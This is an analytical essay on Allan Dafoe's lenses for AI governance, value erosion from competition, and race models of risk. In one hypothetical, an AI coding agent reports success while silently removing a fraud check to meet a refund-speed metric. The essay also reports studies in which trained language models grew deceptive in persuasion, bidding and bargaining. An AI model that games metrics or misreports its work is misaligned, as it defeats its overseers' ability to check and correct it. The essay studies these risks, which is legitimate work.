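# Allan Dafoe's Theoretical Lenses on AI Governance and the Idea of Value Erosion

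## The chapter and its three lenses on AI

AI governance is the body of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the term also covers the aim of making them work well. It includes habits and rules that develop within companies, professions and research communities, as well as what governments do. In May 2022 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, tried to give this young field a theory of how AI affects societies. He classes AI with earlier technologies, from the printing press to the bureaucracy, and uses their known effects to suggest what AI will do. He calls each classification a lens. He offers three for AI itself (as a general purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology) and adds one on governance, which concerns the fit between institutions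 and the problems AI creates.

The argument uses several terms from economics and political science. An externality is an effect of one party's action on others that the party does not pay for or get paid for, such as a factory's smoke. In a collective-action problem, each party acts in its own interest and helps produce an outcome that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Such outcomes can last because they are often equilibria, meaning that no party gains by changing its strategy alone. These problems are worse between states because of what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce rules. Structural risk is harm that comes from actors' incentives and setting, with no single careless or malicious party to blame. Dafoe's example in 2020 was the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg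 and climate change, though it is hard to name a person who should have stopped any of them.

Before 2016 Dafoe was a professor at Yale, where he studied great-power politics and the causes of peace. He then founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, now an independent non-profit, and later joined Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose rivalry worries him. His July 2024 biography in Dafoe's *Select Recorded Talks* lists him as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance there. By March 2026 he was Senior Director, Frontier Strategy and Governance, according to the copy of his homepage in Longterm Wiki's *Allan Dafoe*.

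The chapter draws on a 2018 research agenda and a 2020 forum post, *Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, both of which Dafoe lists beside it as overviews of his thinking. He took the definition of transformative AI, as AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, from the agenda, and much of the account of risk from the post. The chapter's definition of governance, with its descriptive and normative halves, had already appeared in Dafoe (2019), *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of conference slides. The slides define good governance as effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive, and by 2022 he had added "safe". He wrote the chapter about six months before ChatGPT appeared. It is the first of 49 chapters in Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024), *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, whose printed New York edition is dated 2024.

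Dafoe opens with four clusters of extreme risk. The first is inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism, as labour's share of income falls, public debate fragments, and surveillance makes dictatorships more stable. The second is great-power war, which AI could make more likely by speeding up crises until people can't manage them or by rewarding whoever strikes first. The third combines the control of AI systems with the older political problem of keeping armies, corporations and parties answerable to the people they are supposed to serve. The fourth is value erosion, in which competition pushes actors to give up things of value to improve performance.

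By 2022 there were already many lists of what AI might do. Dafoe objects that they describe effects without the underlying mechanisms, so they don't help with effects nobody has listed yet. He wants a scheme abstract enough to apply across policy areas and concrete enough to yield predictions. He stated the view of history behind this more plainly in his February 2025 interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he said that history is more than the sum of everyone's efforts, because the system may push back with equal force against whoever pushes it. If that is right, we can learn something about a technology's consequences from its character that we can't learn from its makers' intentions.

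### General purpose technology

Dafoe defines a general purpose technology as one that provides a valuable input to many processes, economic and otherwise, and enables important complementary inventions. His examples include steam engines, railways, electricity and computers. Such technologies look unimpressive at first because their large effects depend on these complementary inventions. Early printing presses were cumbersome, and early computers were hard to program. Their large effects came after several generations of improvement, when people had developed complementary inventions and reorganized their work around them.

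The technology produces growth by making an input to existing processes cheaper and by making some new processes possible. In principle the gains are large enough for the winners to compensate the losers and still be better off, which is why Dafoe regards AI as an opportunity for every group. But compensation is a political act, and it is hard to insure against the losses or write contracts about them because it is hard to predict whose skills, land or machinery will lose value.

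Workers, firms and asset owners who expect to lose from the technology may resist it or seek protection from it. Dafoe says the results could range from minor regulation to revolution. Similarly, a state that foresees its decline, or a scramble for a newly important resource, has a motive to act aggressively while it still can.

Many general purpose technologies are also strategic because the military-industrial base depends on them. Dafoe considers having their mature forms nearly necessary for being a great power. They are also dual-use, meaning that their peaceful and military applications are hard to separate, so a treaty against the dangerous uses tends to threaten the valuable ones. Arms control is especially difficult for such technologies.

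### Information technology

Dafoe counts something as an information technology if it makes information easier to produce, enhance, compress, store, copy, send, control or use. AI does all of these. Dafoe's example of compression is software that turns hours of video from a public square into a short record of who was there, when, and what they did.

Large firms have an advantage when a service is expensive to develop but cheap to supply. If a firm pays F to develop a service and c to supply it to each user, its cost per user with n users is F/n + c. If F is $100 million and c is $1, a firm with a million users has a cost of $101 per user, while a firm with a hundred million has a cost of $2. The small firm cannot match the large one's price, so the market concentrates. Network effects, where they exist, also concentrate the market, because a telephone system or a social network is worth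 more to each user when more people are on it. Dafoe extends the point to people, arguing that where one performance or one piece of code can reach everybody, a few stars take most of the market and incomes grow more unequal.

Dafoe counters this by noting that information leaks. A competitor can sometimes save years of research just by learning that something is possible, or roughly how it was done. Customers can often copy what they buy, and an employee can carry off files at little direct cost. Leakage, public services such as Wikipedia, and price competition all spread the benefits, so consumption can become more equal even as income becomes less equal. For example, a billionaire uses much the same maps, films and social networks as the median earner.

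Information technologies also shift power within relationships by changing what one party can observe about another. The telegraph made ambassadors and ship captains much less independent, because their governments could now monitor and redirect them. Autonomous weapons could similarly reduce the independence of army officers, whose refusal to fire on civilians has sometimes prevented massacres. But information technologies can also weaken those in power. Public encryption protects individuals from the state, and printing broke up monopolies of belief. Dafoe concludes that it is too early to say whether AI will strengthen the state, weaken it or transform it.

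### Intelligence technology

Dafoe defines an intelligence technology as an innovation in the ability of an entity, such as a person, firm or state, to solve cognitive tasks. The innovation need not be a machine. An abacus qualifies, but so do peer review, the price mechanism and a military general staff.

He arranges these along a spectrum. Tools, such as a dictionary, are at one end. They do one narrow thing and have no effect until somebody uses them. Systems such as markets and bureaucracies are toward the other end, since they are more general and run with less supervision. He uses the term "agents" for systems that behave as if they coherently pursue goals, and his examples include corporations and a monarch's chief adviser.

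An intelligence technology can replace human thought or make it more valuable, and usually does some of each. Mechanical calculators put human calculators out of work but made other mathematical skills more valuable. A competent bureaucracy takes over tasks that a minister once did, but it also lets a minister with good judgment do more. Dafoe treats it as an open question which effect will dominate with AI, and wages, inequality and growth all depend on the answer.

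Control is another problem. Even a tool influences its user's decisions. Governments that measure GDP, for example, pursue GDP, sometimes at the expense of welfare. Systems and agents are harder to control because they can work against the people they serve, and more powerful ones can do so more effectively. Markets misallocate resources when externalities are large. Enron's managers deceived its owners, and Kennedy struggled with his own Joint Chiefs during the Cuban missile crisis. Economists study such cases as principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about what is going on. The standard remedies are oversight, transparency and whistleblower protection, which are meant to close this information gap.

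Dafoe adds that with AI the gap may also be one of intelligence. A shareholder who suspects fraud can hire an auditor who understands accounts as well as the fraudster does. A principal facing a much more intelligent agent may not know what to ask or where to look, and may lack the concepts to understand a truthful answer. Remedies designed for the first gap may not work on the second. Still, Dafoe observes that almost everyone working on controlling AI in 2022 was an AI researcher, and he thinks that experts on institutions, who have long dealt with unruly agents, should be able to help.

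### One software agent under all three

A company with forty programmers that maintains payment software for shops could realistically hand most of this work to an AI agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, cites the conversion of Bun, a codebase of some 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

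Under the general purpose lens, the agent is a cheaper input. The company's costs fall, it can offer products that were not worth building before, and new firms form to sell things that are only viable when code is cheap. Some of the forty lose their jobs, which leads programmers elsewhere to press for protection. The agent is also dual-use, because a list of software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux through which an ordinary user could take over a machine, and drafted repairs.

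We need the information lens to understand who sells the agent. It highlights that a developer trains the model once and rents it to thousands of companies. If the cost structure resembles that of digital maps, the payment company will have few suppliers to choose from. The agent's records also show managers what everybody asked for and when, so they can observe the remaining staff more closely than before. Depending on the contract, the supplier may be able to observe the company too.

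Now suppose the manager tells the agent to make refunds faster. It reports success, and every test passes. She judges the agent by refund speed, and she doesn't know that it improved that figure by removing a rarely used fraud check. Only the intelligence lens covers this problem, because electricity and telegraph lines, unlike the agent, have no aims that could conflict with their owners'. In an ordinary firm, she could ask another programmer to check the work. Here, no one on the staff can read half a million lines of new code, and if she asked a second AI system to do it, she would have to worry about that system too.

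The lenses overlap on jobs but have different implications. Through the general purpose lens, job losses are the usual kind of displacement, and history gives some reason to expect new work elsewhere. Through the intelligence lens, that history is less reassuring, because AI might be able to do the new work too.

### How well the scheme holds up

Dafoe describes the later lenses as special cases of the earlier ones, but concedes that the nesting is imperfect. He says that only some information technologies have been general purpose technologies. He counts a notepad as an intelligence technology, though it hardly drives long-run growth. He also counts a monarch's adviser, while admitting that the word "technology" fits badly there. The three classes therefore overlap, and AI belongs to all of them. If they were nested, whatever held of general purpose technologies would also hold of the classes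 inside them. Since they are not, one has to show separately that each property applies to AI.

Another difficulty with the general purpose lens is that technologies are classed as general purpose partly because of their effects. Dafoe notes that economists devised the concept largely to explain productivity growth. They also apply it with hindsight to technologies that turned out to matter, so it is not very surprising that these technologies tend to grow the economy. The claims about disruption, resistance and rivalry are stronger because the definition doesn't guarantee them, but they too are based on a short list of successful technologies.

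The predictions are also less definite than the list of mechanisms suggests. Information technologies can strengthen or undermine power centres, and intelligence technologies can substitute for labour or complement it, so predicting AI's effects requires looking at the particular case. Dafoe acknowledges this when he asks readers to treat his propositions as hypotheses, but elsewhere he writes that every implication of the general purpose lens will apply to AI. The more cautious position is better supported. He also suspects that the intelligence lens bears on the most important effects, yet calls it the least developed in the literature, which is a weakness in the scheme.

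Dafoe's 2020 post, two years earlier, also offered three perspectives, but these were pictures of the future. In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few machine agents vastly surpass humans. The ecology perspective has a diverse population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. The general purpose technology perspective covers how quite mundane AI could alter wages, surveillance or nuclear stability, and Dafoe thought it closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts. Only this last perspective kept its name in the chapter. The intelligence lens, which includes systems and agents, more or less absorbed the other two, and the information lens was new as a separate heading.

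The lenses of 2022 are more durable than the pictures of 2020, but less useful for deciding what to do now. The pictures differed on where danger would come from, so the weight one gave each affected how broad the effort should be. More weight on superintelligence arriving soon was a reason to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, while more weight on the other pictures called for a broader effort. The lenses are compatible with any of these futures, so they offer less guidance on where to focus.

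### Two rival framings

In 2025 two groups of scholars proposed classing AI differently. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use "normal" in a sense that includes transformative, general purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they accept that AI is one of these. They reject treating it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. In Dafoe's terms, they keep the general purpose lens and reject the extreme end of the intelligence lens.

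Their main argument is that invention, innovation and diffusion happen at different speeds, so a new capability in a laboratory may take a long time to become a product and longer still to change how people work. Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulation if AI is normal, but may need new institutions if AI is exceptional.

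Dafoe, by contrast, guessed that AI would transform economies and politics faster than most earlier general purpose technologies. The evidence since then favours him in software. The Bun conversion was finished work on a program that people use, so the gap between model and product has become small there. But it would be rash to generalise to hospitals or courts, because programmers adopt new tools readily and can test the results in minutes. Genewein and colleagues leave the "normal technology" outcome open. Both sides could accept their further point that even if frontier capabilities stopped improving, cheaper access to today's AI capabilities would make a large wave of automation highly plausible.

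The other framing came from Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who argued in *Science* in March 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies. On their account, such a model is less an intelligent agent than a new way for people to draw on what others have written and learned, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Many of these comparisons also appear in Dafoe's chapter, which classes markets and bureaucracies as intelligence technologies and compares AI with them for that reason. The dispute is therefore about whether AI should also be compared with agents. Leaving agents out loses little when the AI is a chatbot that summarises documents. It is harder to leave them out in the payment company's case, because the manager's trouble began when she gave a system a goal and it worked out for itself how to reach it.

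### A cost claim from 2022, four years on

To show that AI has the cost structure of an information technology, Dafoe made a claim specific enough to check. He wrote that the computing cost of inventing and training a model is often orders of magnitude greater than the later cost of deploying an instance of it. He was comparing the cost of training with that of running one copy, not all the copies customers will ever run.

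Read that way, the claim looks safe in 2026. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. They also conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed workload falls by at least a factor of four a year, because hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year and algorithms by a factor of about three. At that rate, a computing job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices for reaching a given benchmark score have fallen even faster.

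Running AI can still be expensive in total, and each additional user can still add a substantial cost. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $100 for each long programming job. After ten million jobs, the developer has spent as much on running the model as on training it. The fourfold fall applies to a fixed workload, but customers may want the newest system. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI might need much more computation, particularly in contests such as cyber-defence, where cheaper attacks and defences lead both sides to use more. If so, c stays large in the formula F/n + c, and a developer with a hundred million customers has less of an advantage over one with a million than a maker of digital maps would have.

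This weakens the step from costs to concentration. Genewein and colleagues expect the cognitive work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, with interchangeable suppliers. That is hard to reconcile with the information lens, in which a few firms dominate, although Dafoe's own point about leaking know-how would help explain commoditization. Perhaps both are right about different parts of the market. The payment company could have many cheap suppliers for routine maintenance but very few for defending its software against an attacker who rents the best model available.

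## Value erosion from competition: the argument and the objections

A developer who spends another month on safety tests may lose customers, or a decisive lead, to a rival who doesn't wait. This is a safety-performance tradeoff, in which more safety means a lower chance of winning. Dafoe thinks most worries about an AI race stem from this tradeoff. His idea of value erosion extends it from safety to anything of value that reduces performance in a high-stakes contest. In the long run, competition could also favour organisations, countries or autonomous AIs that lack the value, and entrench them.

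Dafoe describes the idea in about a page and doesn't set it out step by step. It seems to need five premises:

1. Keeping something of value lowers performance in a contest.
2. The contest is intense, so extra effort changes who wins.
3. No institution stops the rivals from giving the value up.
4. Those who give it up spread at the expense of those who keep it.
5. The result becomes very hard to reverse.

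The first three premises support a short-run claim about choices. A company may sell its users' data because its rivals do, even though its managers dislike the practice and would stop if a law made every company stop. Their values have not changed, and the damage may be reversible. The last two premises add a long-run claim about selection, which doesn't require anyone to change their behavior. Cautious firms can stay cautious while investors move their money to reckless ones. The reckless firms' advantage accumulates only if the difference in caution persists and successors or copies inherit it.

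Either claim could be true without the other. Rivals might cut corners during a race and restore their standards afterwards. Selection also continues after one type gets ahead, and it may favour another if conditions change. Lock-in therefore requires something that prevents a reversal, such as a winner strong enough to end the contest, or the disappearance of everyone who would want the lost value back. Dafoe says that lock-in could happen but doesn't explain what would prevent a reversal.

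### Three sources for the idea

The long-run claim comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two scenarios in which human minds run on computers and can copy themselves. In the first, they hand over arithmetic, then language, then their own decisions to specialised modules because that is more efficient. The result is a rich economy with nobody conscious in it. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but those who do constant drudgery outcompete those who spend time on humour, friendship and play.

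Bostrom distinguishes dying out from holding an ever smaller share. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One keeps its leisure and grows by 2% a year, while the other grows by 3%. After 500 years the slower group is about 20,000 times richer than it was, but it owns less than 1% of the total. Bostrom regards even this kind of outcome as a disaster, because the fast growers use resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares about how much the slower group has, rather than its share, may disagree.

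Dafoe also argues that selection can take effect early through choice, since a country that expects rivals to overtake it may abandon what it values before that happens. He uses the two scenarios to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, without predicting either. He also doubts that the less efficient would necessarily die out, because intelligent agents, unlike plants competing for the same soil, can bargain for a place in the winning coalition.

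Dafoe also cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano on "greedy" patterns, which try to expand their own influence. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) worries that AI training will produce them, since a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well in training. This could happen inside a single laboratory without any race, and Christiano lists competition among the things that might restrain such patterns. Another part of his essay is closer to value erosion. It describes societies getting better at pursuing what they can measure, such as profit, at the expense of what they care about, while states that try to slow this trend fall behind economically and militarily.

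Dafoe's remaining source is *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines computer emulations of human brains, or ems. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show that factories could make so many ems so quickly that wages would fall to near subsistence. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, most ems would earn just enough to pay for their energy and hardware. Dafoe interprets this scenario as one in which most value that isn't adapted to market competition is lost. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), called the scenario very bright because biological humans would enjoy immense prosperity.

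Caplan's reading depends on humans keeping their property after they stop earning wages, and Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold against much more powerful competitors. Hanson points out that most people in history lived near subsistence, and they still had music and friendship. Dafoe's reading of the scenario as value erosion therefore holds only if competition removes these as well as lowering wages.

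### Privacy, equality and competitive markets

Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and competitive markets. Equality fits the argument well because a state that taxes the rich heavily can lose them to states that don't, and no authority above the states sets a common rate. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, writes that France raised its top income tax rates steeply in 2013. By his account, high earners left, the policy raised little revenue, and the government abandoned it in 2014.

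Privacy is a weaker example of value erosion. Commenting on Dafoe's 2020 forum post, a critic blamed its decline on governments, which face little direct competition, and on consumers who trade it for better or cheaper services. Consumers who knowingly make that trade get something in return for their privacy. The loss looks more like erosion when they can't see what they are giving up, or when every available service requires the same trade.

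The critic also doubted that competitive markets count as a value. Many people at least want to protect such markets, and the example makes sense if competition between states weakens market competition within them. Dafoe's evidence is a talking point Mark Zuckerberg prepared for Congress, which claimed that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A company facing a break-up would have said so whether or not it was true, so the talking point shows how a firm can use foreign rivalry to resist regulation, but not that Facebook's size helped America compete. Carvalho gives a better reason to take the example seriously. He expects the US government to pick winners among AI companies to stay ahead of China, partly because competition at home reduces profits and therefore the incentive to invest.

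### Safety that buyers will pay for

The same critic objected more broadly that competition often improves safety, because buyers of cars and baby products will pay extra for it and companies advertise it. Where competition reduces safety, buyers typically think the added safety is too small to justify the price. The critic agreed that competition will probably make AI less safe, but attributed this to externalities, since an unsafe AI endangers people who neither built it nor bought it. The critic argued that AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

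Another reader mentioned seat belts, which carmakers took decades to include by default. The critic replied that when Ford offered them as a $27 option, only 2% of its buyers chose them. On this view, carmakers neglected safety because their customers also neglected it.

Dafoe answered that he meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than that of a customer choosing a product. Because competition will reward safety that helps a company win, he suggested using the word only for safety that doesn't contribute to performance. This answers the example of baby products, but it also makes the tradeoff true by definition. How much of this kind of safety exists is still a factual question. There may be little for a child's car seat, because parents look for safety when they choose one, but there is probably a lot for an AI system whose worst failure would harm strangers.

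He then defined competitive pressure as the slope of the odds of winning, meaning how much a party's chances improve with more investment while its rival's investment stays fixed. Suppose winning is worth $10 billion to a company, and skipping some tests would save time. If the company is level with its rival and the saved time raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, skipping the tests is worth $1 billion. If it is far ahead and its chance rises from 97% to 98%, skipping them is worth only $100 million. A company that values the tests at $300 million will skip them when the race is close and keep them when it is far ahead. The slope is also flat for a company that is hopelessly behind, and Dafoe noted that more pressure makes some competitors drop out.

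Dafoe accepted that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse, but he denied that racing depends on it. A person can rationally accept more danger to keep up in a more intense contest, as in the war of attrition, where each player pays only its own bid. He added that a race itself creates an externality, because whatever raises one party's chance of winning lowers the other's. So the critic was right that externalities are important, but they can harm a rival rather than the public.

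But competition that harms a rival can still benefit others. When two bakers compete, each takes customers from the other, but the public gets better bread. Effort is wasted when rivals compete for a fixed prize and nobody else benefits. AI development has some of both features, since a better model is useful to its customers, but only one side can hold a military or commercial lead.

### Whether history is reassuring

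People have become richer, healthier and freer over the last two centuries, despite intense military and economic competition. Dafoe reports that this is a common objection to the idea of value erosion. One of his replies is that earlier technological revolutions were less beneficial, and that the adoption of farming did not obviously improve people's lives.

His other reply is that the recent improvement depended on economic conditions that AI could change. Industrial machinery made human labour more productive, and knowledge economies rewarded educated, free workers. States that wanted wealth and power therefore needed citizens who were educated and supportive. If AI replaces more labour than it complements, and governments no longer depend on their citizens' support, competition may stop favouring what people want.

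Bostrom had made a similar argument about living standards. Incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, and it could do so because humans reproduce slowly and often want few children. Minds that can copy themselves would remove that limit on population growth. He also warns that only planets where evolution went well have observers to look back on it. That weakens the evidence from the history of life, but it barely weakens the evidence from the last two centuries, because people could observe societies that stagnated as easily as ones that progressed.

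Carvalho adds a mechanism that Dafoe leaves out, which is that workers had influence because they could threaten the social order as well as because they were useful. The gains from industrialisation came slowly and after great upheaval, and Western states built their welfare systems partly because they feared socialist revolution. Carvalho worries that capable AI and robots would end elites' dependence on other people for production, innovation and military power, and with it their reason to keep institutions such as public education. He presents this as a tail risk that could arise through short-sighted adaptation, without a conspiracy. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to culture, arguing that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation.

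These arguments weaken the objection from history, but they don't show that the trend will reverse. The conversion of Bun shows that AI can take over a large job in one occupation, but not whether it will reduce the value of labour across the economy. Dafoe's reply is best read as conditional on that reduction, which is still uncertain. Even if it happens, citizens who lose their economic leverage may still have votes.

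Dafoe also thinks the slowness of value erosion could help or hurt. People would have time to notice and coordinate, but the problem may never seem urgent. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job.

### Technological determinism

The argument that competition determines the future can sound like technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society and leaves people little choice. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that a generation of scholars known as social constructivists rejected that view. They studied inventions closely and found that people with competing visions made decisions and tried approaches that failed. They also objected that talk of inevitability deprives citizens of the chance to imagine alternatives.

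Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces us to adopt technologies. He is answering a saying from that debate, that technology merely opens a door. People can build what they like on a small scale, but to spread a way of life they need resources, and eventually they have to withstand their neighbours. If one group gains an advantage from a technology, others must adopt it or risk losing out. Much of this pressure works through anticipation. States can reform before they lose a war, just as engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes.

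Dafoe's main case is Japan. Its rulers brought gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and the country largely kept its feudal order for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannon. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

The Japanese case supports the claim that competition limits how long a society can refuse a useful technology. It also shows that a society can sometimes refuse for a long time, since the sea protected Japan for generations. But Dafoe chose the case because it is unusually clear-cut, so we can't use it to judge how often competition is decisive. The case also doesn't show that what competition destroys is good, because many people would not regret the loss of a society dominated by samurai.

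Wiblin objected that Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, hardly designs its cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot, but he thinks it still matters. He gave the example of Britain's local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes considered well suited to the country's tradition of local democracy. They lasted until the Second World War, when they became too costly and Britain moved towards a national grid.

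Dafoe's position is weaker than determinism, since a society can refuse a technology as long as it can bear the disadvantages or its rivals refuse it too. He also believes that individuals can matter greatly at pivotal moments, which is one reason he went to advise the leaders of DeepMind. The constructivists' moral complaint still applies, because companies that say competition left them no choice may be exaggerating the pressure, as Zuckerberg had a strong incentive to do.

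### Language models trained to win

Experiments with language models test the short-run claim more directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. Another model simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained the writers on the versions that the majority preferred and, in a variant, on the audience's reasons as well. A separate model then checked the messages for disinformation and other misbehaviour.

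Training usually made the messages more successful, and misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. Some percentage increases look large because the starting rates were low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Llama's misrepresentation of products rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although silicone wasn't in the product description.

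Some of the results don't look like a tradeoff. After the simpler form of training, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often, but its win rate against the untrained model rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

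When El and Zou showed people product descriptions by Llama, the trained version won 520 of 925 comparisons. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to humans, though the result doesn't show whether false claims were responsible. A larger limitation is that El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but never compared strong competition with weak competition. A monopolist that trained its sales model on customers' reactions might get the same result. The experiment is therefore better evidence that optimising for approval can erode honesty than that competition does.

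Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested direct competition by having six models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. The client, also a model, could not see the bidders' true abilities. After Qwen3-Max reflected on a session and rewrote its own instructions, its win rate rose from 12% to 56% in the setting that permitted deception, and it deceived more intensively. But even without explicit permission to deceive, the models told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of the single-round sessions before any revision. Ying and colleagues call the process evolution, but each model revised only its own strategy, and only once, so the study tells us little about selection in a population.

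Competition can also leave both sides worse off. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models that learned to maximise their own gains in bargaining became deceptive without being specifically rewarded for it. When both bargainers learned this way, they destroyed welfare.

Rules can prevent some of this, but how well they work may depend on where the pressure comes from. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes simulated marketplaces in which sellers had reputations and, in some versions, warrants to back their claims. With warrants, deception was close to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or a debt crisis. But in a price war, deception was about as common as in markets with reputations alone. The pressure in Dafoe's argument also comes from aggressive rivals.

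### A safety rule that depends on rivals

AI companies have to decide in advance how to respond to less careful competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which specifies safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

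The stated reason, which was not commercial, was that one company's safeguards prevent less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. Still, the rule lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are. Two companies with this rule could not lower each other's standards, because each would have to remain stricter than the other, but a third company without the rule could lower the standards of both.

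## How much risk rivals would accept: the race models

Without a rule like OpenAI's, how far rivals lower their standards depends on how much they expect to gain by winning and lose in a disaster. Economists and political scientists have built race models to work this out. These models use a few quantities, and Dafoe's lenses suggest where each might come from. Dafoe doesn't connect his lenses to the models, so the table is an interpretation of his scheme.

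| Lens | What it suggests about a race | Quantity in a race model |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose technology | Wealth and military power depend on AI | The size of the prize |
| Information technology | Economies of scale reward a small lead, but know-how leaks | How steeply effort changes the odds, and how easily rivals catch up |
| Intelligence technology | Developers may lose control of what they build | The chance and cost of a disaster |

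### A one-in-three chance of war

Dafoe worries most about a race between great powers. He avoids calling it an arms race, because in 2022 most of the rivalry concerned supply chains, infrastructure and prestige. But he fears that governments could come to see AI as they saw nuclear technology in 1945 and start crash programmes. Their armed forces might then use unreliable systems in cyberwar, where waiting for human approval would be too slow.

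Dafoe uses the war of attrition, a game in which two players raise the cost of a conflict until one gives up, to estimate how much risk rivals would accept. He treats it as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid. The bids stand for costs or risks.

Suppose each player privately knows what the prize is worth to it, and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let b(z) be the bid of a player whose value is z. If a player with value v makes that bid, it wins when its rival's value is below z, which happens with probability z, so its expected gain is vz − b(z). In equilibrium no player gains by bidding as if it had a different value, so this expected gain must be greatest at z = v, which requires b′(v) = v. A player with value 0 bids 0, so b(v) = v²/2.

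*Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a paper on auction formats, gives a shortcut for calculating bids. A player's all-pay bid equals what it would bid if only the winner paid (here v/2) times its chance of winning (here v).

The average of v²/2 is 1/6 and the average value of the prize is 1/2, so each player gives up, on average, a third of the average prize. Dafoe then imagines a leader who, compared with the status quo, would gain as much from winning as they would lose from nuclear war. For this leader, giving up a third of the prize is equivalent to accepting a 33% chance of war, and Dafoe concludes that such a leader should be willing to race up to that level of risk.

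Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) note in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that the winner of a true war of attrition pays only the second-highest bid. With private values of this kind, each player still pays 1/6 on average, so the simplification is harmless.

But a third is an average, and some players would accept more risk than that. If war would mean a loss of 0.5, a player who values the prize at 0.5 bids 0.125, which is equivalent to a 25% chance of war. A player who values it at 0.9 bids 0.405, which is equivalent to an 81% chance.

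The figure also depends on neither side knowing how much the other values the prize. If both know that it is worth V to each of them, any predictable bid loses to a slightly higher one, so the players have to bid at random. In the only equilibrium, every bid between 0 and V is equally likely. Each player spends V/2 on average, and Baye and colleagues show that the bids use up the whole prize in expectation, leaving each player an expected gain of zero. On Dafoe's conversion, each side then accepts an average risk of 50%.

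Spending falls when the players are unequal. If the prize is worth 100 to one player and 50 to the other, and both know this, the first bids 25 on average. The second bids 12.5 on average, counting the half of the time it bids nothing. Baye and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to differences in ability, which suggests that a lopsided race wastes less than an even one.

Dafoe also cites a finding that two-player contests use up 50% of the prize. The figure comes from lottery-like contests, in which a player who spends x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). Another unit of spending raises that probability by y/(x + y)², so for a prize worth V, a player keeps spending until Vy/(x + y)² = 1. When both spend the same amount, each spends V/4, for a total of V/2. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a general formula that agrees, since it leaves each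 player with a net gain of V/4.

The lottery's 50% is the two players' combined spending, while the 33% is for each player. Each player spends 25% of the prize in the lottery, 33% in the auction with private values and 50% in the auction with known values. Spending is lowest in the lottery because extra effort only improves a player's odds, while in an auction the smallest lead wins outright. With five players in the lottery, each spends only 16% of the prize, but together they spend 80%.

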